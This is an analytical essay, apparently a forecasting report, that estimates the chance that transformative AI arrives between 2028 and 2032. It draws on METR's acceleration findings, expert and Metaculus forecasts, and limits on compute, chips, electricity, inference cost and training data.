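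Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways. Some of the remaining evidence is weak. In informal polls and interviews, staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with overall progress only twice as fast, unless something other than their own effort limits progress, such as waiting for experiments to run. An index of benchmarks has the same problem as the time horizon, because a point gained this year may not have been as hard to gain as a point two years ago.

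Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the group's timelines much shorter in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which is before the window starts.

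These dates come from several methods. A straight extrapolation of recent progress in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The estimates agree well but are far from independent, because most rest on figures from one company over roughly one year.

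The group's own model deserves more caution. In August, even its most aggressive version put the chance of a speed-up as large as METR's findings now imply below 4%. The group kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and these have a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Because the speed-up was so unlikely under the model, the model may be wrong, and if so, the matching futures are a poor guide to what comes next. The group says it could not reach strong conclusions about where the model went wrong.

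Still, the result pointed to more acceleration than even informed people who already expected short timelines had predicted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their surprise should shift an onlooker's estimate more than another benchmark score would.

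### What other forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI automates its own research during 2027, was too fast, and the group's August model was then too slow. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Lifland's median date for the automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Forecasts that move this much in a few months could easily move back.

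AI Impacts has the largest sample. In autumn 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. They gave a 10% chance by 2037, and a 50% chance by 2116, that every occupation could be fully automated. Individuals disagreed widely, and the middle half of their median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to after 2120. AI researchers are not necessarily good at forecasting AI, and the 13-year shift in the 50% date for tasks within one year suggests that many of these answers were loosely held.

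Leaders in AI safety expect AGI much sooner than AI Impacts' respondents do, and agree with each other more. At a summit on existential risk in February 2026, 59 people allowed the organisers to publish their answers. The middle half of their median dates for AGI ran from about 2032 to 2037. The summit's definition was easier to meet, with a threshold of 90% where AI Impacts' said "all", but the difference in who was surveyed probably matters more. People who think AGI is coming soon are more likely to work on its risks, and they talk to each other.

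The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist by 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does. The panel had just underestimated how fast the 80% time horizon would grow, so its long timelines deserve less weight. They still deserve some, because forecasters can misjudge a benchmark and yet be right that benchmark performance runs ahead of useful work.

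In late July, the median Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Both forecasts were made before METR's report on Anthropic. Metaculus users have a good track record on many questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a track record on questions like these.

### From a median to a probability for the window

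Most of these forecasts are medians, but betting on the window requires the chance that the milestone arrives between two dates. The simplest conversion assumes that, if the milestone hasn't arrived yet, it has the same chance of arriving each year. If the median is m years away, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is 2^(−t/m).

With a median of four years, the chance that transformative AI has not arrived is 2^(−0.5), or 71%, after two years and 2^(−1.5), or 35%, after six. This forecaster therefore puts 29% on arrival in the first two years, 35% on the two-to-six-year window, and 35% on later or never. The forecaster in the opening section had the same four-year median but put 55% on the window, because she thought arrival in the first two years was unlikely.

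| Median, in years from December 2026 | Before the window | Inside it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 38% | 13% |
| 4 | 29% | 35% | 35% |
| 6 | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| 10 | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| 20 | 7% | 12% | 81% |

(Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

The probability that transformative AI arrives in two to six years changes little as the median forecast moves from two years to six. A later median shifts the remaining probability from before the window to after it.

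A conditional median needs another step. The Institute's panel put 2050 as the median only for worlds in which AGI arrives this century, and gave those worlds 80%. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 80% × 50%, or 40%, and the panel's overall median is later than 2050. Spreading the 80% over the century with a constant yearly chance gives about 12% by December 2032, of which 4 points come before the window. (Multiplying two medians from a group is only approximate, because the person with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other.)

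Old forecasts also need updating for the time that has passed. Interpolating between AI Impacts' two dates gives about 22% by the end of 2032. But roughly 8 of those points fall before the end of 2026, and machines still can't do every task. Removing those points and scaling up the remaining probabilities gives about 15%.

### Why the tail is long

Assuming a constant yearly chance usually gives too little weight to very late dates, because nobody knows what the yearly chance is. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that current methods are nearly sufficient, with a median wait of two years, or that something important is missing, with a median wait of 30. Her overall median is six years, but she has a 25% chance of waiting more than 30 years, whereas a constant yearly chance with the same median would give a 25% chance of waiting more than 12.

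Her forecast also changes if six years pass without the milestone. The probability that current methods were nearly sufficient falls from 50% to about 13%, and her median moves to 24 years further away. Someone reasoning perfectly well with a forecast like this would keep postponing the date, so repeated postponement isn't proof of the bad faith that forecasters are often accused of.

The milestone can also be late by much more than it can be early. It can't come before tomorrow, but a war, an agreement to stop or a missing idea could delay it for decades. Even the AI Futures Project's forecasters had wide 80% ranges for superintelligence in January 2026, with Kokotajlo's running from 2027 to 2195 and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Their November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so anyone using them for a bet would need to lower the probabilities they imply to account for the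 chance of one.

### Combining the two

The milestone here is AI that can do nearly all remote work, whether or not employers use it. Three cases cover most of what the trend could mean. The weights and chances are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the sum.

| What happens | Weight | Milestone by December 2028 | Milestone by December 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI goes on speeding up its own development | 30% | 60% | 90% |
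| Horizons double every four to seven months, and real work follows some years behind | 40% | 10% | 55% |
| The trend slows sharply, or never carries over to untidy work | 30% | 2% | 10% |
| Weighted total | | 23% | 52% |

The second case gets 55% because the 33-fold gap between METR's chart and OpenAI's own work implies that AI will become able to reliably complete tasks that take a person a work-year between the end of 2030 and the summer of 2034. The first case gets only 30% because it rests mostly on one company's redacted evidence.

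The other forecasts are lower on average.

| Forecast | By December 2028 | By December 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 4% | 12% |
| AI Impacts' researchers | 5% | 15% |
| AI safety leaders | about 15% | 25% to 50% |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | 21% | 50% |
| AI Futures Project | about 65% | about 80% |

(The AI Futures Project's figures extend its range for the end of 2027 by guesswork, as does the safety leaders' figure for 2028.)

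The second column averages about 39%, which is probably a little low for remote work because some of its milestones include physical tasks or a model car, which makes them harder. Weighting the trend and the forecasters equally gives about 45% by December 2032, or break-even odds of roughly 1.2:1 against. About half of that 45% falls before December 2028, so someone who bets that AI will reach the milestone within the window, rather than by the end of it, would lose in about half the cases where AI reaches it by December 2032.

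The chance that AI has also transformed the economy by December 2032 is much lower. Companies would probably need the technology by about the end of 2030, and the same reasoning puts the chance of that at roughly one in three. If the economy then has an even chance of changing that much within two years, the overall probability is about 17%, or odds near 5:1 against. Someone who accepts the first estimate could therefore still be right to bet heavily against economic transformation at even odds.

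## How much depends on more computing power

Since 2020, developers have trained their largest models with about five times as much compute each year as the year before. Nearly every trend in the previous section comes from those years, and nobody knows how much of the progress would have happened if compute had grown more slowly. If compute was responsible for most of it, a two-to-six-year timeline depends partly on whether developers can get the chips, electricity and loans to keep increasing compute.

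Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* splits the compute argument into two claims, that compute will remain the main limit on progress and that developers will get enough of it in time. The argument fails if either claim is false, but timelines could still be short, because AI might also speed up its own development. Convergence Analysis describes seven ways transformative AI could arrive by 2035, and only one relies on more compute alone.

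Better algorithms may depend on compute. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* notes that in chess engines and some optimisation software, algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as hardware has. These similar contributions would be an odd coincidence if better algorithms came purely from clever ideas. They make more sense if some methods work only on powerful hardware, or if researchers need a lot of compute to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI treats this explanation as speculative, but if it is right, slower growth in compute would also slow improvements in algorithms.

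### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI publishes most of the public figures, many of them in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* and Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | 5x since 2020 | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3x since August 2024 | From 80,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) to at least the equivalent of 700,000 |
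| New AI computing capacity sold worldwide | 2.5x since 2024 | Growth was about 6x in 2023 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | |

Epoch AI gives the fivefold figure a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, which is equivalent to fourfold growth per year. Companies now publish little about training, so there may have been larger runs since.

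Training runs have been growing about twice as fast as the world's supply of new AI chips, partly because developers have been training for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow only about threefold a year.

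Developers can also give a single run a larger share of the world's chips. In 2025 the largest runs used about 2.5% of installed AI capacity while they were under way, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. If supply grows 2.5x a year, training compute grows 5x, and runs don't get longer, that share has to double every year, reaching 20% in 2028 and 80% in 2030. A single run could hardly take 80%, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute for all their work in 2025. Unless chip supply speeds up, growth in training compute will probably have to slow to roughly the growth rate of supply by around 2028 or 2029.

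### What could slow it

There looks to be enough **money** to keep adding computing power for the next two years. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which Benjamin Todd updated in October 2026, puts frontier AI revenue at about $100 billion a year and its annual growth rate so far this year at 5.5x. At that rate, revenue would reach $1 trillion in about 16 months. At 2024's threefold rate, it would take 25 months. Epoch AI projects that the computers for the largest training runs of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, or nearly 1% of US GDP. Todd thinks increasing training compute another hundredfold after 2028 would cost trillions of dollars.

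The companies that build the data centres have less room to increase spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, and lenders can change their minds quickly. If AI revenue keeps growing, investors and lenders will probably keep funding the expansion, but a year of disappointing revenue could end it well before any physical limit does.

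**Electricity** may be slow to arrive, but AI companies can afford to pay a lot for it. One of the largest sites, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run it at full capacity costs about $675 million a year. The $35 billion spread over five years is $7 billion a year, so tripling the electricity price would raise the total yearly cost by less than a fifth.

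Building enough power plants to keep up with demand is difficult because regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could delay them. Todd cites forecasts of AI's share of US electricity supply in 2028 that range from 3.5% to 8.4%. Companies can ease the problem by spreading one training run over several sites, and Epoch AI expects them to do this more often.

**Chips** look like a harder limit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. While most of its advanced production went into phones, AI chip production could grow by taking over that capacity. AI chips now use about half of it, so after one more doubling, their production could grow only as fast as TSMC built new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Todd thinks that from 2029 ASML might be able to supply only enough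 machines for world chip production to grow 20% a year. If chips also improved by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 56% a year, far below the recent rate.

Depending on one company in Taiwan, TSMC, is a risk. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion before 2030. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories there, though AI companies could continue for a while with the chips they already had.

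The post *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* quotes a higher estimate of chip supply, which Epoch AI made in 2024. It allows a training run of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, with a range from 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in July 2025, it would pass the central figure in early 2030 and reach the top of the range around spring 2031. So even this estimate doesn't support fivefold growth through the whole window.

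Memory matters too, especially for agents, which have to keep track of long tasks. By Epoch AI's newer index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6x. Memory therefore doesn't seem to have held agents back so far, although demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply.

Bigger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) sets out how long a developer has to wait at each level of investment.

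| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

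Investors will probably fund a thousandfold expansion in stages, seeing what each stage's models earn before deciding on the next. A longer wait at one stage delays every later stage. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had $1 trillion of compute around 2030. With the longer waits, it would have that much around 2035.

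This slowdown has not yet appeared in company spending. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2x a year when Epoch AI made the estimate, and OpenAI's yearly spending on compute is now growing 3x. Stock and spending are different measures, but neither suggests a slowdown. Worldwide, Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new capacity has slowed since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the usual one or two years. The estimate could still be right about 2029, because the longest waits begin at spending levels that no single developer has yet reached.

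### Todd's argument about 2028 to 2032

Todd argues that powerful AI is most likely to arrive while computing power and the number of people working on AI are growing fastest. He expects computing power to keep growing quickly until at least 2028, and the research workforce until about the end of the decade. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress needs more and more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025. At that rate it would reach 300,000 in 2033, but it would run out of suitable people to hire long before then.

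AI could overcome these limits by earning enough to pay for its own expansion, or by doing the research itself. If it does neither by about 2028 to 2032, progress slows. Todd estimates advances that used to take two years would take five to seven if growth in both compute and researchers slowed dramatically.

He very roughly gives a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, 30% that it arrives later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, though he says these numbers can move by 25 points depending on the day. If "the next few years" means by the end of 2029, the probability is about 13 points a year until then and 5 points a year from 2030 to 2035. Part of that drop occurs because less probability is left by 2030. The chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, falls only from 16% to 11%, which is a milder fall than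 his argument suggests.

### What a slowdown does to the date

Suppose that from December 2026 compute grows 5x a year and algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, so effective compute grows 15x a year. Suppose too that the milestone needs four years of this growth, a factor of about 50,000, or 4.7 orders of magnitude. Without a slowdown, it arrives in December 2030.

The first two years of growth cover 2.35 orders of magnitude, half the distance. If compute then grows only 2x a year while algorithms still improve 3x, effective compute grows 6x a year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude. At that rate, the remaining 2.35 orders of magnitude take 3.0 years, and the milestone arrives at year 5.0, in December 2031.

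If researchers need compute for their experiments, algorithmic progress will slow as well. Slowing compute growth from 5x to 2x a year cuts its rate by 57% on a logarithmic scale, and the same cut slows algorithmic progress from 3x to 1.6x a year. Effective compute then grows only 3.2x a year, or 0.505 orders of magnitude. The remaining growth takes 4.7 years, so the milestone arrives at year 6.7, in the summer of 2033, which is outside the two-to-six-year window.

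The table repeats the calculation for closer and more distant milestones, and adds a column for compute growth of 1.5x, close to the limit Todd thinks ASML might impose. In every case, growth slows after two years and the window ends at year 6.

| Years needed at full speed | Compute 2x, algorithms 3x | Compute 2x, algorithms 1.6x | Compute 1.5x, algorithms 1.32x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
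| 3 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

A slowdown in 2028 makes no difference to someone who thinks AI is two years from the milestone, but any of these slowdowns moves a five-year estimate beyond the two-to-six-year window. The timing of the slowdown also matters. If fast growth lasts three years instead of two, the 6.7 in the table becomes 5.3.

The example assumes that the milestone needs a fixed amount of effective compute, and that compute and algorithms can fully substitute for each other. Epoch AI doubts that anyone knows such an amount. It says that compute trends can't predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, because benchmarks miss some of the hardest work and AI may have weaknesses that more scaling doesn't fix. The example also assumes that growth slows overnight, although a gradual slowdown is more likely, and that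 AI doesn't help with the research. That last assumption makes the dates too late if METR is right about the speed-up at Anthropic.

### The yearly chance

The chance of arrival in a given year depends on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose that each further tenfold increase has a 13% chance of being enough, if AI hasn't already reached the milestone. While effective compute grows 15x a year, the yearly chance is 15%. It falls to 7% when growth slows to 3.2x, and to 4% in the slowest case in the table. If the slowdown to 3.2x comes in December 2028, the chance of arrival by December 2032 is about 45%, as in the previous section.

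The chance is therefore highest in the last years of fast growth. If those are 2029 and 2030, it peaks inside the window, especially if today's models are too far from the milestone to reach it in 2027. After the window, the chance is much lower. If the milestone hasn't been reached by December 2032, a forecaster who accepts the 7% figure should expect to wait about ten more years. At 4%, the wait would be about 17 years.

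This makes a later deadline less valuable to the short side than it seems. On the same figures, the short side has a 28% chance of winning in the two years to December 2028, but moving a deadline from December 2032 to December 2034 adds only about 7 percentage points to its chance. The previous section converted medians into probabilities by assuming a constant yearly chance, which is too simple for bets that run past the window.

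This picture could be wrong in several ways. Chip supply might grow more in response to demand than Todd's limits allow. TSMC spent only $150 billion on capital equipment in the last five years, and an AI industry earning trillions could pay for far more. New methods might also arrive in time. Todd notes that whenever one source of progress has seemed about to run out, researchers have found another, as they did with reasoning models in 2024. And software might keep improving without more compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, concludes that this has a good chance of happening.

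Sceptics can instead argue that the yearly chance of transformative AI has no peak. If AI can't do long, poorly defined work because nobody knows how to train it for such work, more compute won't help much, and the yearly chance may be low now as well as later. But more compute lets researchers try more ideas, so they are more likely to find even a missing idea while compute is growing fast.

The growth could also end sooner. A recession or a deliberate pause could slow compute before 2028, and either would favour the long side.

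### Time horizons with slower compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth would do to METR's trend. They start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The constant β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much experiments help. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The equations fit that pattern only if the growth rate of horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so that halving compute growth also halves horizon growth.

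Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers had used nearly the same algorithms and varied the compute. Horizons grew fairly steadily, by a factor of about 2.8 for each tenfold increase in compute. The researchers don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to shrink a little at the highest levels of compute.

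They then used OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the gains from compute tail off, the delays are longer, and even week-long tasks at 50% reliability come seven years late, compared with two in the main forecast.

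The 2033 date already looks too late because the researchers used the old seven-month doubling time, and horizons have since doubled about every four months. Their rule is still useful with newer figures, and it implies that if compute growth falls from 5x to 2x in December 2028, doubling times become 2.3 times as long. The next table applies this to the previous section's dates for work-year tasks at 80% reliability. The rows for real work assume the 33-fold gap between METR's chart and OpenAI's internal figures stays constant.

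| Tasks | Doubling time before the slowdown | No slowdown | Slowdown in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's | 4 months | April 2029 | November 2029 |
| METR's | 7 months | August 2031 | April 2035 |
| Real work | 4 months | End of 2030 | October 2033 |
| Real work | 7 months | Summer 2034 | Early 2042 |

A slowdown in the growth of computing power barely matters if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months and METR's tasks are a good guide to real work. But if AI does as much worse on real work as OpenAI's figures suggest, the slowdown delays the work-year milestone beyond the two-to-six-year window, even with a four-month doubling time.

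The proportional rule leaves out the possibility of a software-only explosion, in which AI improves algorithms so quickly that compute stops mattering. It also leaves out human researchers, but including them makes little difference. When Whitfill and colleagues did so, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

In the previous section, the case where real work lags behind METR's trend had 40% of the weight and a 55% chance of reaching the milestone by December 2032. If a slowdown in 2028 were certain, about 30% would be more reasonable than 55%, and the weighted total from the trend would fall from 52% to 42%. A 50% chance of a slowdown would lower that total by five points, or the overall estimate by two or three after averaging with the other forecasts. The case where the trend slows sharply already accounts for some of that reduction, so the overall estimate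 can stay at roughly 45%.

### Whether longer thinking is too expensive

The way developers use compute has also changed. They once improved models mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They now use much more compute for reinforcement learning and for inference, which means running the model, often for a long time on one problem. Each customer request adds to the cost of inference, while the cost of pretraining stays the same however many people use the model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) stresses that the effects of scaling up inference depend on whether companies use it to serve customers or as part of training better models.

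Ord is pessimistic about the economics. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises his main claims that reinforcement learning gives much less for each increase in compute than pretraining or inference does, and that most recent gains in reasoning came from letting models think for longer. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that METR's chart leaves out the cost of the work, which may be rising even faster than the length of the tasks AI can complete. If so, AI might be able to do a month-long project well before it is cheaper than hiring somebody.

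Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of this but disputes how long the burden lasts. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability has fallen by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level. The reply also notes that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3.

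Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested the claim about agents by comparing what AI and human experts cost for the same task. AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost had not risen at each new model's 50% horizon. Horizons still doubled about every three months when Redwood capped AI's cost at 1/32 of the human cost. For example, an expert on $100 an hour would cost $1,600 for a 16-hour task, so the cap for AI would be $50.

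Part of the dispute is about what counts as rising cost. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a longer task naturally takes more compute, just as it takes a person more hours, so AI becomes less competitive only if its cost rises relative to the human's.

Suppose Ord is right that AI's cost per hour of human work doubles every time its horizon does. Going from 16 hours to a work-year takes seven doublings, so AI that started at 1/32 of the human cost would end up at about four times it. Even at the slowest price decline that Epoch AI reports, ninefold a year, AI would be cheaper than the human again in about seven months. On these numbers, inference costs could delay the use of AI by months, but they don't look like a reason to expect a delay of decades. Those price declines are for past milestones, though, and work-year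 tasks might not get cheaper as quickly.

Costs could still decide a bet. OpenAI's models wrote more than 100 billion tokens on the way to its claimed solution of a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, according to 80,000 Hours. At $1 to $5 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens cost $100,000 to $500,000, all for one answer. A company could pay for a demonstration long before ordinary customers could afford the same ability. Such a demonstration would count for both Metaculus questions on general AI. Someone betting on longer timelines has a better chance with the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because it caps the cost.

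## How much depends on more training data

A developer that uses more compute also needs more text to train on. Developers once paid little attention to this. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but learned from only 300 billion tokens, and its successors grew much faster than their datasets. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best combination at each level of compute. They found that model size and text should grow about equally fast. To test this, they used the same compute as the older Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

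The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the amount of text D that suits a compute budget C is

D = √(20C/6)

A hundredfold rise in compute therefore calls for about ten times as much text, or twelve times by one of the methods Hoffmann and colleagues used.

Many developers use far more text than this. The rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run for millions of customers. Meta trained the small version of Llama 3 on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

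### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) is the source of the standard estimate of the supply. Villalobos and colleagues started with the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index and estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens of text. Only 10% to 40% of that is good enough to train on, but developers can use the good text several times. Adjusting for both gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from Epoch AI of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, or about a year earlier if they trained on five times as many tokens per parameter.

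The AI Index, a yearly review of the field, repeated that range in 2026, according to Data Stewards, a site about data policy. The supply of text has probably changed little, since web text grows only about 3% a year. Demand is easy to re-estimate by starting from Grok 4 and assuming compute grows fivefold a year.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Text needed (tokens) | Share of a 300-trillion stock | Date |
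|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 41 trillion | 14% | July 2025 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 130 trillion | 43% | December 2026 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 410 trillion | 136% | May 2028 |
| 5 × 10²⁹ | 1,300 trillion | 430% | October 2029 |
| 5 × 10³⁰ | 4,100 trillion | 1,360% | Spring 2031 |

On this trend, the largest run would need the whole stock at the start of 2028. That point passed in August 2026 if the stock is only 100 trillion tokens, and comes in mid-2029 if it is 1,000 trillion. The table assumes all training compute goes into pretraining, which is no longer true. If half goes into reinforcement learning, the later dates slip by about five months.

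So human text can't support fivefold growth in pretraining through the window, and may run out before the window opens. Continued growth then depends on how well developers can replace it.

### Using the same text again

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, training on the same data up to about four times worked almost as well as training on new data. Useful gains continued to about 16 passes and ended at around 40. But the 300 trillion figure already includes the benefit of repetition, so only better ways of repeating data would raise it.

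The obstacle is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for this to the usual scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of passes, and the new letters are constants. The penalty is zero with one pass, rises with more passes or a larger model, and falls with more unique text. Past a certain point, another pass makes the model worse. Strong weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's parameters towards zero during training, cut the penalty by about 70%.

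Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how much a developer could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used up to 30 times the normal weight decay and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models (an ensemble). They estimated that this would match the best result of ordinary training with 5.17 times less text. Since the text needed grows with the square root of compute, a fivefold reduction would support 25 times as much compute, or two more years of growth at the recent rate.

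It would be rash to count on all of that, because the estimate assumes unlimited compute and the main experiments used 200 million tokens, over a million times less than the stock of text. But better recipes are still appearing. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that an existing recipe, applied to 100 million tokens, stopped improving at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Its own recipe was still improving at ten times that compute because it adjusted the training settings as models grew and then added more models to the ensemble.

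### Images, video and text written by AI

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that all the images on the web are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and all the video to 1,350 trillion. Adding these to the raw web text gives about four times as much data as the text alone, which would delay a shortage by less than two years at fivefold growth. They concluded that this was too little to prevent one. Epoch AI later suggested that such data might expand the stock tenfold or more. The two estimates differ because nobody knows how many words of text a minute of video is worth. Much video also teaches a model little of what an office worker needs to know.

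Private messages and closed social networks could add perhaps two quadrillion tokens, but training on them would be a serious breach of privacy, and no single company holds them all.

AI can produce text in almost any quantity. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model trained repeatedly on its own output can lose the rarer patterns in the original data, so its writing becomes more uniform and less like human writing. Mixing in human text reduces the problem, as does having the model rewrite existing web pages instead of inventing new ones.

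AI-written data is most useful when something other than the model can distinguish good output from bad. AlphaGeometry was able to learn to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data because a program can check a proof. Without such a check, it is much less clear where new knowledge would come from.

### From text to tasks

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks takes this further. A developer gives the model a task, such as repairing a program, and an environment to work in. The model makes many attempts, and a grader, usually an automatic one such as a set of software tests, scores each attempt.

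Training a model on its own attempts at problems needs very little human writing. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems, and that the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts at them. Epoch AI also argues that such training can enable a model to do tasks it could not have done before, however long it was allowed to think.

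But a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter and heard that developers want a model to succeed at a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, and may discard the task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Developers therefore need harder tasks as their models improve.

| Item | Typical cost |
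|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website to practise on | $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| Compute for training on one task | $2,400 |

Most of these prices come from the interviews. The website price is from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of such copies. The compute figure is from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, which assumes that a task is used in five training runs, each with 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per run. Mechanize builds environments, so it has an interest in persuading developers that expensive tasks are worth buying.

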